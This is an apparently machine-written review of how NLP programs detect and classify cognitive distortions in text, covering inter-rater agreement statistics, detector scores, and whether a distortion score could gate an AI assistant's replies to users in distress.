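# Detecting cognitive distortions in user messages as a safety signal for AI assistants

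## What cognitive distortions are and how an assistant could act on them

Cognitive distortions are habitual patterns of negatively biased thinking, such as assuming that a friend must be angry because she has not replied, or taking one bad grade as proof of stupidity. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment for depression, anxiety and other conditions, teaches people to notice these patterns and question them. Researchers have also used natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write programs that look for distortions in text. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) covers 38 studies from 2004 to May 2025. A developer could attach such a program to an AI assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, so that the assistant replies differently when a message contains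 distortions. It is harder to tell whether this would make anyone safer than whether the program can find the distortions.

CBT rests on the idea that people respond less to events than to their own reading of them. In their treatment manual *Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, Beck, Rush and colleagues (2024) describe a man who doesn't apply for jobs because he believes he is incompetent, then takes his unemployment as proof. Therapist and patient test such a belief by writing it down, looking at the evidence on both sides, considering other explanations and, often, trying something out in daily life. For example, a patient who thinks her friends have dropped her might call one and suggest meeting. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* divides the core technique, cognitive restructuring, into four steps: identify the thought, identify how it is distorted,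 challenge the distortion, and rebut the thought. A program that labels distortions does only the second step.

### Where the list came from

Aaron Beck, the American psychiatrist who developed cognitive therapy, began as a psychoanalyst and looked for evidence that depression is anger turned inward. Beck and colleagues recount that his depressed patients expressed less hostility than other patients, and that their dreams centred on loss and defeat. Beck came to think that the patients' negative beliefs were the problem. He set out this theory in a 1963 paper with "cognitive distortions" in its subtitle (Beck Institute, 2026). The first major trial comparing cognitive therapy with antidepressant medication, in 1977, favoured cognitive therapy, according to *A Brief History of Aaron T. Beck, MD, and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*. Bathina et al. (2021) state in *Individuals with depression express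 more distorted thinking on social media* that cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is as effective as antidepressants in the short term and more effective in the long term.

Beck's early list had six types. *Turkish Version of the Cognitive Distortions Questionnaire* gives them as arbitrary inference, selective abstraction, overgeneralisation, magnification and minimisation, personalisation, and absolutistic dichotomous thinking. David Burns, another psychiatrist, gave the patterns plainer names in his 1980 self-help book, *Feeling Good*, and expanded the list to ten. The examples here are invented.

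| Distortion type | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing thinking | Sorts things into two extremes with nothing in between | "I got a B, so the whole term was a waste." |
| Overgeneralisation | Draws a general rule from one or two events | "That date went badly. They always will." |
| Mental filter | Dwells on one bad detail and leaves out the rest | "Forty people clapped, but all I can think about is the man who yawned." |
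| Disqualifying the positive | Refuses to count good evidence | "I passed, but only because the exam was easy." |
| Jumping to conclusions | Treats a guess as fact, about other people's thoughts (mind reading) or about the future (fortune telling) | "He checked his watch, so I bore him." "I'll freeze in the interview." |
| Magnification and minimisation | Inflates the bad, sometimes into disaster (catastrophising), or shrinks the good | "I sent the wrong file. They'll sack me and I'll lose the house." |
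| Emotional reasoning | Takes a feeling as proof | "I feel guilty, so I must have done something wrong." |
| Should statements | Holds people to rigid rules | "I should never need help with this." |
| Labelling | Turns one act into a verdict on a whole person | "I forgot her birthday. I'm a monster." |
| Personalisation | Takes the blame for events that had other causes | "The team lost because I came to watch." |

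Researchers have never fully agreed on a list of cognitive distortions. Burns (2014), in *Checklist of Negative and Positive Distortions*, calls the tenth type "Blame" and extends it to blaming others. *The Relationship between Depression Severity and Cognitive Errors* cites a 2005 review that identified 17 types. Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019) used 15 in *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text* and note that published lists range from five to 50.

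The types also overlap. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues, 2026) counts the sentence "I will never amount to anything" as fortune telling, all-or-nothing thinking and personalisation. Burns describes labelling as an extreme form of overgeneralisation. A rater who must pick one type often has several defensible choices, which is one reason trained raters disagree.

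A deeper difficulty for software is that a distortion lies in how a person reaches a thought, and the same words can come from good or bad reasoning. In one example from the manual by Beck and colleagues, an employee who does not get a raise concludes that his boss thinks he is worthless. The thought counts as a distortion because nobody else got a raise either and his performance review was positive, but the sentence he would type includes neither fact. If his review had been bad and everyone else had got a raise, his conclusion would be gloomy but not absurd.

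### Distortion, distress, crisis signal and delusion

Ordinary distress is a reasonable response to its cause. Shickel and colleagues had four psychology students label journal entries from an online therapy programme for college students. In one entry, a student whose grandfather had just died worried about how the family would cope. The student was unhappy but thinking clearly, and the entry is listed as an example of text with no distortion. The distorted examples include a student who forgot a meeting with an advisor and concluded "I'm incompetent".

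A distortion doesn't necessarily mean danger either. Suppose a healthy man with no thoughts of harming himself writes after a dinner party, "The soufflé collapsed. Everyone must think I'm hopeless." This is a clear example of mind reading, but he has forgotten about it by the next morning.

A crisis signal is evidence in a message of suicidal thinking, self-harm or another emergency, and the message can be calm. A user might write, "I have decided to end my life this weekend. My papers are in order and my sister will take the dog." The writer doesn't exaggerate or guess what anyone else is thinking, so a distortion detector has nothing to find. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), which tested large language models (LLMs), gives a less explicit case. The user reports losing a job and then asks which bridges in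 New York are taller than 25 metres. An appropriate reply would not list any, but this message contains no distortion either. A detector has only the message, whereas a clinician who talked to either writer might well uncover distortions, since Beck and colleagues give "My life has no value, and I can't change that" as an example of the thoughts that support suicidal impulses.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against plain evidence, such as "The neighbours have put a transmitter in my tooth." It differs from a distortion mostly in how the person responds when someone questions it. Beck and colleagues write that most patients without psychosis can tell what is likely to be true if they think about it carefully, but tend not to do so when emotion is strong. CBT depends on that ability. The distinction is less clear in severe depression, where patients find it harder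 to consider that they might be wrong. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which describes a system for emotional-support chats, grades distortions by severity and lists an inability to question the belief as one sign of the highest grade, though a single message will rarely show this inability.

A message can contain both a distortion and a crisis signal, and the two call for different replies. For example, "They'd all be better off without me" is both mind reading and a crisis signal. The same 2026 work includes a marking scheme for AI counsellors, in which the lowest mark, labelled "Severe Clinical Error", goes to a counsellor that ignores risk and keeps debating the thought. Any system that responds to distortions would therefore need to check for a crisis first.

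### Detection, classification and their scores

Detection means deciding whether a text contains any distortion, and classification means deciding which types it contains. The simplest programs use a marker lexicon, a fixed list of phrases that count as signs of a distortion. The English list behind the helpline study by ten Thij and colleagues has 241 phrases. "Never" counts towards all-or-nothing thinking and "I am a" towards labelling, whatever the topic, so "I am a nurse" would match. Other programs learn from examples labelled by people. Newer ones prompt a language model. The prompt in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) lists ten types, and the model must name at most two, with the dominant one first, or answer "No Distortion".

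Researchers test a detector by running it on text that people have already labelled and counting the matches. Shickel and colleagues did this with 1,799 of the journal entries. The counts in this table are calculated from the rates they reported and may be off by a few entries.

| | Program flagged | Program did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters found a distortion | 1,563 | 42 | 1,605 |
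| Raters found none | 138 | 56 | 194 |
| Total | 1,701 | 98 | 1,799 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 1,563 of 1,701, or 0.92. Recall is the share of distorted entries that the program flagged: 1,563 of 1,605, or 0.97. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which here gives 0.95. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs. A program with perfect recall and a precision of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.55.

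The F1 of 0.95 makes the program look better than it is. Almost nine in ten of these entries were distorted, because they came from people in treatment who were logging their anxieties. A program that flagged every entry would have had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. The real program wrongly flagged 138 of the 194 undistorted entries (71%), and its F1 for identifying undistorted entries was only 0.38. Shickel and colleagues also give two averages of the F1 scores for the two groups: 0.66 when each group counts equally (macro F1) and 0.88 when each counts according to its size (weighted F1). All four scores describe the same program on the same entries, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is.

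### From a score to a changed reply

A gate is a rule that changes what an assistant does when a detector fires. It works in four steps:

1. The user sends a message. The developer has already chosen how much text goes to the detector, perhaps only this message, perhaps the last ten.
2. The detector returns a score, say between 0 and 1, or one score for each distortion type.
3. The rule compares the score with a threshold that the developer set.
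4. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate action follows. Otherwise the assistant replies as usual.

Suppose a user writes "I missed one deadline and my career is over", the detector returns 0.83 and the threshold is 0.70. The system then adds an instruction to the assistant's input: ask what happened before giving advice. With a threshold of 0.90 nothing would have changed. A lower threshold catches more of the distorted messages and usually brings more false flags with them, so the sensible setting depends on what the action costs when the flag is wrong. From least to most intrusive, the main gate actions are:

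- a softer tone, which the user may never notice;
- a question, such as "What makes you think she's angry?";
- a comment on the thought itself, which names the pattern or offers another reading of events;
- a notice with a helpline's number;
- a switch to another model, perhaps one with tighter limits on what it will discuss;
- an alert to a person, who might be a reviewer at the company, a relative or the emergency services.

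The middle of the order is debatable, since a user may be less bothered by a silent switch of model than by a helpline number in reply to a complaint about cooking. A CBT therapist would respond to a distortion by asking what the thought is based on and by offering another reading of events, but not all therapists work that way. Sage and colleagues explain that acceptance and commitment therapy tries to change the person's relationship to a thought, rather than its content.

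A developer could also skip the separate detector and rely on the assistant to recognise distortions, using the whole conversation. The user may already have mentioned that nobody got a raise, and if not, the assistant can ask. Context also helps detectors. Sage and colleagues cite a 2022 study of text messages between patients and therapists in which adding earlier turns raised the F1 for detection from 0.68 to 0.73. A separate detector is easier to inspect because developers can log its scores, count its mistakes on labelled text and adjust its threshold, whereas an assistant's judgement is mixed into the wording of its reply. That judgement can also be poor. The study with the bridges question found that language models responded appropriately less often than 16 human therapists did, and that larger models were no better overall. It dates from April 2025 and newer models have replaced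 the ones it tested, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen now.

### Why distortions might be a useful signal

Distortions appear in people's wording, which is most of the evidence a text-based assistant has. Bathina et al. describe how CBT therapists already listen for verbal markers such as "should" and "must". ten Thij and colleagues make a similar point about helpline chats, where counsellors can't hear tone of voice or see body language. Distortions are also common in depression, and depression often accompanies suicidal thinking.

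The most attractive argument for detecting distortions is that a person might write "nothing I do ever works" weeks before writing anything about suicide, and some people never write about suicide. Shickel and colleagues suggest that detectors could give early warning of more severe mental illness, but they tested only how well a program reproduced the labels that people had given to single passages.

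However, most people think in distorted ways some of the time, as Sage and colleagues acknowledge. A link between distorted language and depression is therefore not enough to justify using a distortion score as a gate. An assistant can already look for explicit crisis signals and consider the whole conversation. The evidence would have to show that the score identifies people in danger whom those checks miss, without flagging too many others, and that the people who receive changed replies benefit from them.

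## How far trained people agree on what is distorted

Researchers score distortion detectors against human labels, so the scores depend on how consistently people apply those labels. In published studies, agreement between raters ranges from barely better than chance to very good, partly because the studies use different texts and different statistics to measure agreement.

### From raw agreement to kappa

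Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is common. Suppose two people each mark 90% of a set of journal entries as distorted, choosing at random without reading them. On average, they will both mark 81% of the entries (0.9 × 0.9) and both leave 1% unmarked (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that could bias a reader, explains the chance term as the agreement two annotators would reach if each marked texts at random at their own usual rate. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the shares of texts to which the first rater gives each label, and b₁, b₂ and so on for the second rater's shares. Chance agreement is then

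pₑ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

and, with pₒ for raw agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. In the journal example, raters who read the entries and agreed on 91% of them would have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial. The cut-offs are a convention, and a kappa high enough for counting distortions in a million posts may be too low for deciding how to answer one person.

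### The Therapist Q&A dataset

Therapist Q&A is a public collection of questions from people seeking help, with answers from therapists. Shreevastava and Foltz (2021), in *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, had annotators label 3,000 of the questions, and several later projects have trained or tested programs on these labeled questions. Annotators marked each question as either "no distortion" or the dominant one of ten distortion types, and could add a second type when it was too hard to choose just one.

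Two annotators both labelled about 730 of the questions. They agreed 61% of the time on whether the text was distorted, and 33.7% of the time on the dominant label. Counting secondary labels raised agreement on the type of distortion to about 40%.

These are raw figures, and Shreevastava and Foltz did not report kappa. It can be estimated on three assumptions. The first is that both annotators called 39.2% of the texts undistorted, which is the share in the whole dataset. The second is that they spread the other 60.8% evenly over the ten types, at 6.08% each, since the types were about equally common overall. The third is that two "no distortion" labels counted as a match in the 33.7%. For distorted or not,

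pₑ = 0.392² + 0.608² = 0.523, so κ = (0.610 − 0.523) ÷ (1 − 0.523) = 0.18.

For the dominant label,

pₑ = 0.392² + 10 × 0.0608² = 0.191, so κ = (0.337 − 0.191) ÷ (1 − 0.191) = 0.18.

The estimated kappa for detection depends on the share of texts each annotator is assumed to have called undistorted, but it is low in all three cases considered here. It would be 0.07 if both had called 30% of the texts undistorted, 0.22 if both had called half of them undistorted, and 0.28 if one had called 30% undistorted and the other 60%.

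After correction for chance, the annotators agreed equally well on whether a text was distorted and on which type of distortion it showed, although the raw figures make the first task look easier. The same assumptions also imply that, out of every 100 texts, both annotators called about 41 distorted and 20 undistorted, and they split on the remaining 39. They gave the same type to about 14 of the 41, or a third, where guessing would have matched a tenth, so they had some shared idea of which distortion they were seeing. For a gate that fires on any distortion, the 39 split texts matter more than disagreement about type.

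These annotators may have been inexperienced. Sage and colleagues list them as non-experts, though they also say the dataset has detailed labelling guidelines. Studies with better-qualified raters mostly report higher agreement.

### Higher figures elsewhere

Shreevastava and Foltz compare their result with an agreement rate of 61% from an earlier study, the same as their own figure for detection, but the earlier figure is a Cohen's kappa, not raw agreement. Rojas-Barahona, Tseng and colleagues (2018) reported a kappa of 0.61 ± 0.09 in *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts*, then wrote it as a percentage in their text. With the label shares of Therapist Q&A, two raters would need a raw agreement of about 81% to reach a kappa of 0.61 for detection.

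In the 2018 study, two psychological therapists labelled 50 posts from Koko, a peer-support platform, marking as many of 15 "thinking errors" in each post as they liked. They typically agreed on three or four, and one of them marked one or two more. On the same posts, their kappa was 0.90 for the writer's emotions and 0.92 for the situation, such as work or bereavement. Careless reading can't explain their lower agreement on distortions, because they agreed almost perfectly on emotions and situations.

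People without clinical training can also do better than 0.18. For the master's thesis *Automated cognitive distortion detection and classification of Reddit posts using machine learning*, Sochynskyi (2021) used posts from a Reddit forum on depression and wrote a guideline with a definition, an example and check questions for each type of distortion. The thesis supervisor independently labelled 300 of the posts. Neither rater was a mental health professional, but they reached a kappa of 0.57 on whether a post was distorted and 0.42 on the type. For *Detection and Positive Reconstruction of Cognitive Distortion sentences* (2024), two postgraduates with a background in psychology labelled 4,001 short sentences from Chinese counselling forums and marked 1,129 as distorted. The paper reports their "internal consistency" as 88%, which Sage and colleagues read as raw agreement. If that is right,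 and if each rater marked the same share of sentences as distorted as in the full dataset, kappa was about 0.70.

Two other teams had people invent distorted thoughts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *C2D2 Dataset*, collected 7,500 thoughts in Chinese from trained volunteers, who also labelled one another's work. Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, collected about 10,000 in English from crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

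| Study | Text source | Raters | Unit and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreevastava and Foltz | Questions to therapists | Two non-experts | Whole question; distorted or not | Raw 61%; kappa about 0.18 (estimated) |
| Shreevastava and Foltz | The same | The same | Whole question; one of 11 labels | Raw 33.7%; kappa about 0.18 (estimated) |
| Rojas-Barahona and colleagues | Peer-support posts | Two therapists | Whole post; any of 15 types | Kappa 0.61 |
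| Sochynskyi | Reddit depression forum | Two informed non-professionals | Whole post; distorted or not | Raw 78.7%; kappa 0.57 |
| Sochynskyi | The same | The same | Whole post; one of 10 labels | Raw 55.5%; kappa 0.42 |
| *Detection and Positive Reconstruction of Cognitive Distortion sentences* | Chinese counselling forums | Two psychology postgraduates | One sentence; distorted or not | 88%, apparently raw; kappa about 0.70 (estimated) |
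| Wang and colleagues | Chinese thoughts written to order | Trained volunteers | One thought; one of 8 labels | Mean kappa 0.67 |
| Maddela and colleagues | English thoughts written to order | Five selected crowd workers per thought | One thought; any of 10 types | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36 |

The survey by Sage and colleagues lists a kappa of about 0.5 for detection in text messages between patients and therapists, one of 0.82 for a set of social media posts, and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for several raters) of 0.83 for detection in videos of real and staged therapy conversations, where raters could hear voices and see faces. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* reports 0.73 for distortion types in emotional-support chats, an average of separate kappas for each type. Ranking these studies by their figures would be a mistake because the studies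 differ in language, text length, list of types and number of labels allowed per text. Sage and colleagues abandoned their planned pooled comparisons for similar reasons.

### Invented thoughts and discarded disputes

Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.67 among volunteers who had taken the same training and labelled thoughts that other volunteers had invented. They chose people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they often have distorted thoughts, trained them for two days and kept 24 of the original 50. They gave volunteers one of 450 everyday scenes, such as catching a cold just before a project deadline, and had them write ordinary thoughts as well as thoughts showing particular distortions. Three volunteers voted on each label. A thought invented to illustrate a distortion such as mind reading should be easier to label than a paragraph from a person in distress, so agreement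 on real messages may be lower.

Raters don't always agree on texts written to order, however. In the study by Maddela and colleagues, workers also wrote thoughts to fit a named pattern, and the raters were selected for their record of good work, but alpha was only 0.36. These raters had less training than the Chinese volunteers and could tick every pattern they saw, whereas the volunteers had to choose one. No study in the table had the same raters label both invented and natural texts, so how much inventing the texts affects agreement is unknown.

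Invented texts differ from real ones in at least one way that should matter. Shickel and colleagues collected both kinds, and in the patients' journals they saw what they call cascades, with two, three, four or more distortions in a single entry. They saw none in the recollections that crowd workers wrote in response to a description of one distortion.

Agreement also rises when researchers discard the texts on which annotators disagree. For their dataset of distortion types, Shickel and colleagues kept a journal entry only if most of their four annotators had picked the same type. They acknowledge that they may have lost valuable information this way, especially where several distortions occur together. Sage and colleagues criticise such filtering more strongly, arguing that it removes the borderline cases, which may be the most typical of real life. In Therapist Q&A, deleting the 39% of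 texts on which the annotators split would produce perfect agreement on detection (a kappa of 1) without making anyone better at recognising distortions.

In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of a related task, two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into categories, including a residual one for posts that fitted nowhere else. Their kappa was 0.378 on all the posts and 0.514 on the 513 that both had placed in a substantive category. The study warns that the second figure only shows where the disagreement lies, and shouldn't be read as the agreement that better guidelines would produce. An assistant can't exclude messages that are hard to categorise, so the figure for all the posts is the relevant one.

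### A language model that agrees with itself

If people label distortions inconsistently, a language model might do the labelling instead. Neha Sharma, Navneet Agarwal and Kairit Sirts of the University of Tartu tried this in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, published at a conference in May 2026. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, relabel 2,530 texts from Therapist Q&A that people had already labelled. Both models were versions from 2023 and 2024, which are now old.

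Each model labelled each text five times under each of two prompts, one allowing at most two types and the other any number. The researchers also used two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. This produced 40 labellings of each text. They avoided a temperature of zero because a model that always gives its most likely answer is trivially consistent.

The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating the five runs as five raters. Suppose four of the five runs report personalisation in a text. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs then agree, so the agreement for that text is 0.6. The average agreement over all texts replaces pₒ in Cohen's formula, and the chance term is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all verdicts that are "present". The researchers calculated kappa separately for each type and for "no distortion", then averaged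 the results.

GPT-4 at the lower temperature scored 0.78, and GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.63 depending on the settings. When the prompt allowed two types, GPT-4 was most consistent on "no distortion", at 0.93, and least consistent on mental filter, at 0.46.

The researchers then kept only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs and set aside texts with no such label. They trained a smaller language model, MentalRoBERTa, once on GPT-4's labels and once on the human ones. The table gives results for GPT-4 at the lower temperature with the two-type prompt. The last two columns show the F1 scores adjusted with the kappa formula, using the F1 of random guessing as the chance term.

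| Task | Weighted F1, GPT-4 labels | Weighted F1, human labels | Chance-corrected, GPT-4 labels | Chance-corrected, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted or not | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Dominant label | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels scored better, though their advantage in detection is small after the correction. Each classifier was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels, so the comparison shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, not that they are more accurate. A rule that labeled every text of more than 100 words as distorted would be perfectly consistent and very easy for a classifier to learn, but it would be useless for identifying distortions.

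To find out whose labels were right, the researchers drew 101 texts at random from those on which GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed. Three psychology experts, two of them practising clinicians, saw each text with both sets of labels in random order, without being told which set came from GPT-4. They could choose either set, both or neither, or agree partly with one. Each expert favoured the two sources almost equally often.

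The experts also disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Two of them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, but the third expert's agreement with them was only 0.16 and 0.11. The third expert rejected both sets of labels for 45% of the texts, compared with 5% and 9% for the other two. The 0.20 probably understates how well such experts would agree on ordinary messages, because every text in the sample was already in dispute and the six possible answers gave them more ways to differ. Still, their disagreement means they could not settle which labels were better.

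The researchers argue that consistency has to come first, since nobody can test whether labels are right if they change from run to run. That is reasonable, and they don't claim to have shown that GPT-4's labels are valid. But five runs of one model are much less independent than five people. The runs share the same training and prompt, so a systematic error recurs in every run and raises the kappa.

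In one text from the study, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. GPT-4 found personalisation 19 of the 20 times it labelled the text, while GPT-4o found no distortion 18 of 20 times. Both models were highly consistent, but at least one was wrong. The models also gave consistent but different answers across the dataset. At the lower temperature and with the two-type prompt, GPT-4 settled on emotional reasoning for 38% of the texts and GPT-4o for 12%. For the distortion called labelling, the shares were 2% for GPT-4 and 14% for GPT-4o.

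### Why readers disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the types overlap, and extra context can make it worse. In one of Sochynskyi's examples, "He never truly loved me" is all-or-nothing thinking after a break-up, but it could also be mental filtering if the writer has just described a happy trip to Paris. Maddela and colleagues' raters often confused discounting the positive with mental filtering, fortune telling with catastrophising, and personalisation with labelling. Mind reading and should statements overlapped least with other types.

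The lists of distortions vary, and some contain types that are easy to confuse. Sage and colleagues found 24 categories in use across the studies they surveyed, eight of which appeared in a tenth of the studies or fewer. The list that Rojas-Barahona and colleagues used has one entry for making overly negative predictions and another for expecting a bad outcome on little evidence. Other lists contain types that rarely occur in practice. Of the 15 types that Shickel and colleagues' annotators could use, three had no entries in the final set of patients' journals, and a fourth had one.

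The name of a distortion type can affect how people use it. Sochynskyi's guideline put both exaggerating a problem and playing it down under "catastrophizing". The thesis reports that it was psychologically hard to apply that label to posts describing domestic violence or sexual abuse.

People also disagree about whether a text contains any distortion at all, which overlapping types and competing lists can't explain. A text can be ambiguous because it never states a thought. When Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts looked at texts their experts had disagreed on, they found many that describe events, emotions or experiences and leave the reader to imagine what the writer concluded from them. In one, a woman says that she wanted to live with her boyfriend, but he didn't want to, and their arguments seemed to push him towards leaving. The human annotators found a distortion in this text, but GPT-4 did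 not. Both found distortions in another text, by a woman in an abusive marriage.

Other texts state a thought clearly but, like the employee's sentence about his boss, leave out the facts needed to judge it. The annotators of Therapist Q&A could not check what the writers said, and Shreevastava and Foltz point out that a writer's account of the situation may itself be distorted. Sochynskyi's guideline treats "They hate me" as jumping to conclusions when it stands alone, but as undistorted if the writer has just described violence from their parents. Two raters who assume different missing facts will disagree without either being mistaken. *BAIT* argues similarly that trained annotators can disagree in good faith. Its own annotators' average kappa was 0.53, which it describes as expected for such a task.

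Raters also differ in how much evidence they need before they label something a distortion. Sochynskyi saw distortions more often than the second rater did, one of the two therapists in the Koko study tended to find one or two more than the other, and the third Tartu expert rejected almost half of what the others mostly accepted. A detector trained on one such rater's labels reflects that rater's threshold even before its developer sets one.

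### What raises agreement, and whether it raises accuracy

The annotators of Therapist Q&A discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, so the final labels show no disagreement. The discussion will have corrected some plain errors, such as a missed sentence, but it may also have let the more confident person win, and the final labels look the same in both cases. A better test of agreement is to have the annotators label a new batch separately after the discussion. That would show whether they had come to share a standard, but not whether the standard was correct. To check that, researchers would need evidence from outside the group, such as the judgement of a clinician who had interviewed the writer.

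Using fewer distortion types has an uncertain effect on agreement. Sochynskyi's kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.57 when the ten labels became two. In Therapist Q&A, the same step nearly doubled the raw agreement but left the estimated kappa at 0.18. Merging two categories in *Beyond the Keyword* raised kappa only from 0.378 to 0.403. Coarser labels are more often right because they are less specific, but they give an assistant less to act on, since it can't tell from "distorted" alone which question to ask.

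Training and written guidance probably help, judging by the Chinese volunteers and Sochynskyi's guideline, but neither study had an untrained group for comparison. Training can also teach everyone to make the same mistake. The Tartu researchers examined a small sample of the C2D2 thoughts and judged them too short and lacking in context for anyone to detect distortions reliably, even though the volunteers had agreed on them at 0.67.

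Follow-up questions are more promising because they add evidence. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* notes that a therapist in a clinic would ask about the thoughts behind an account before naming a distortion, and it suggests drawing out those thoughts before labelling begins. Koko did something similar by requiring users to describe a problem and then give their "most negative take" on it, which gave the two therapists a stated thought to judge. This may be one reason the therapists' agreement reached 0.61, although they also had professional training. No study in the table measured agreement before and after a follow-up question.

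The wording of the question would matter, because someone who has to give their most negative take will give one whether or not they believe it. Raters may then agree that the take is distorted but be wrong about how the person thinks. A neutral question, such as "What makes you think so?", carries less of that risk and can also bring out the missing facts.

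## How well programs detect and classify distortions

Published programs are moderately good at detecting distortions in text from people seeking help, but poor at naming the type. They do much better on sentences written to illustrate a distortion. Most published scores come from models well out of date. Newer models may do better, but improvement is hard to see because researchers score programs against inconsistent human labels.

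### How a program turns a message into a label

The oldest programs apply hand-written rules. COGNO, from 2004, used cues such as verb tense, negation and grammatical person to assign a text to one of ten types of distortion. Sage and colleagues report that it had a macro F1 of 0.61 on polished examples from the psychological literature. A marker lexicon is a cruder rule-based method that only checks for phrases.

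Word-feature programs build their own lists from labelled texts. The program counts the words and short phrases in each text and learns a weight for how strongly each one points to a label. It then scores a new message by adding up the weights of the words it finds and converting the total into a score. Shickel and colleagues used this method to classify crowd workers' recollections. Their classifier linked "assume" and "convinced" to mind reading, which makes sense, but it also linked "pulled" and "ticket" to the fallacy of fairness (resentment that life isn't fair), presumably because several workers wrote about being stopped by the police.

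Programs trained on few examples often learn the topic instead of the distortion. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, built a program that scores weighted phrases and gives longer ones priority, so that a match on "not a bad thing" cancels the match on "bad". They read the phrases that several versions of the program had learned and discarded about 90% as irrelevant, including "the bus", "left leg" and "my mother". Being able to see and delete these phrases is an advantage of the method.

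Fine-tuned language models use the context around each word. A model such as BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text. The developer then adds an output for each label and trains the model further on labelled examples. Such a model can in principle distinguish "I should be home by six" from "I should never need help", although both contain "should".

Large models can identify distortions from instructions alone, using a prompt that lists the distortion types and asks which ones a text contains. Diagnosis of Thought, a 2023 prompting method, has the model separate facts from the writer's thoughts, reason for and against those thoughts, and describe the underlying pattern before naming a distortion. ERD (extraction, reasoning, debate), from 2024, first extracts the passages that may be distorted and then has several copies of a model debate the classification.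 According to Sage and colleagues, Diagnosis of Thought sometimes beat fine-tuned models but gave inconsistent reasons on ambiguous texts, and ERD was very sensitive to prompt wording.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection*, combined prompting with training. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 divides the message into emotion, logic and behaviour.
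2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each list possible distortions. Every candidate comes with a type, the words that express it and a score for how prominent it is.
3. A small network, which has learned from labelled texts, weighs the candidates using these scores and combines them with a numerical summary of the whole message.
4. The network chooses one of ten types.

"Multiple-instance" means that each training label applies to the whole message, so the network has to learn which candidates matter. On a set of Korean counselling texts, the candidates omitted the expert-approved type only about 9% of the time, but the final F1 was 0.51. The models usually proposed the right type but had more difficulty choosing it over other plausible ones.

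### A comparison with clinicians

*Automated Detection of Cognitive Distortions in Text Exchanges* (Tauscher, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison between programs and trained people. The study used 7,354 text messages that 39 patients had sent to clinicians during a 12-week texting programme. The patients had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder or major depression, and nobody prompted them to produce distorted thoughts.

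A licensed counsellor and a rater with a master's degree in psychology looked for five distortion types. Both labelled 2,318 messages from nine of the patients, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.51. They then divided the remaining patients between them. To compare the raters with the programs, the researchers also calculated an F1 score between the two raters, treating one rater's labels as correct.

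The last column of this table gives the F1 of a program that flags every message, calculated from the number of messages with each label.

| Label | Messages | Between raters | Word features | Fine-tuned BERT | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distortion | 1,793 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Catastrophising | 1,092 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Mental filtering | 632 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
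| Jumping to conclusions | 594 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Overgeneralising | 263 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| "Should" statements | 192 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

BERT's detection score was within 0.01 of the raters' and well above the score for flagging every message. It would score a random distorted message higher than a random undistorted one 83% of the time. It did worst on "should" statements, scoring 0.20 against 0.41 between raters. It had only 192 examples of these, which may be why it did poorly despite the key word "should".

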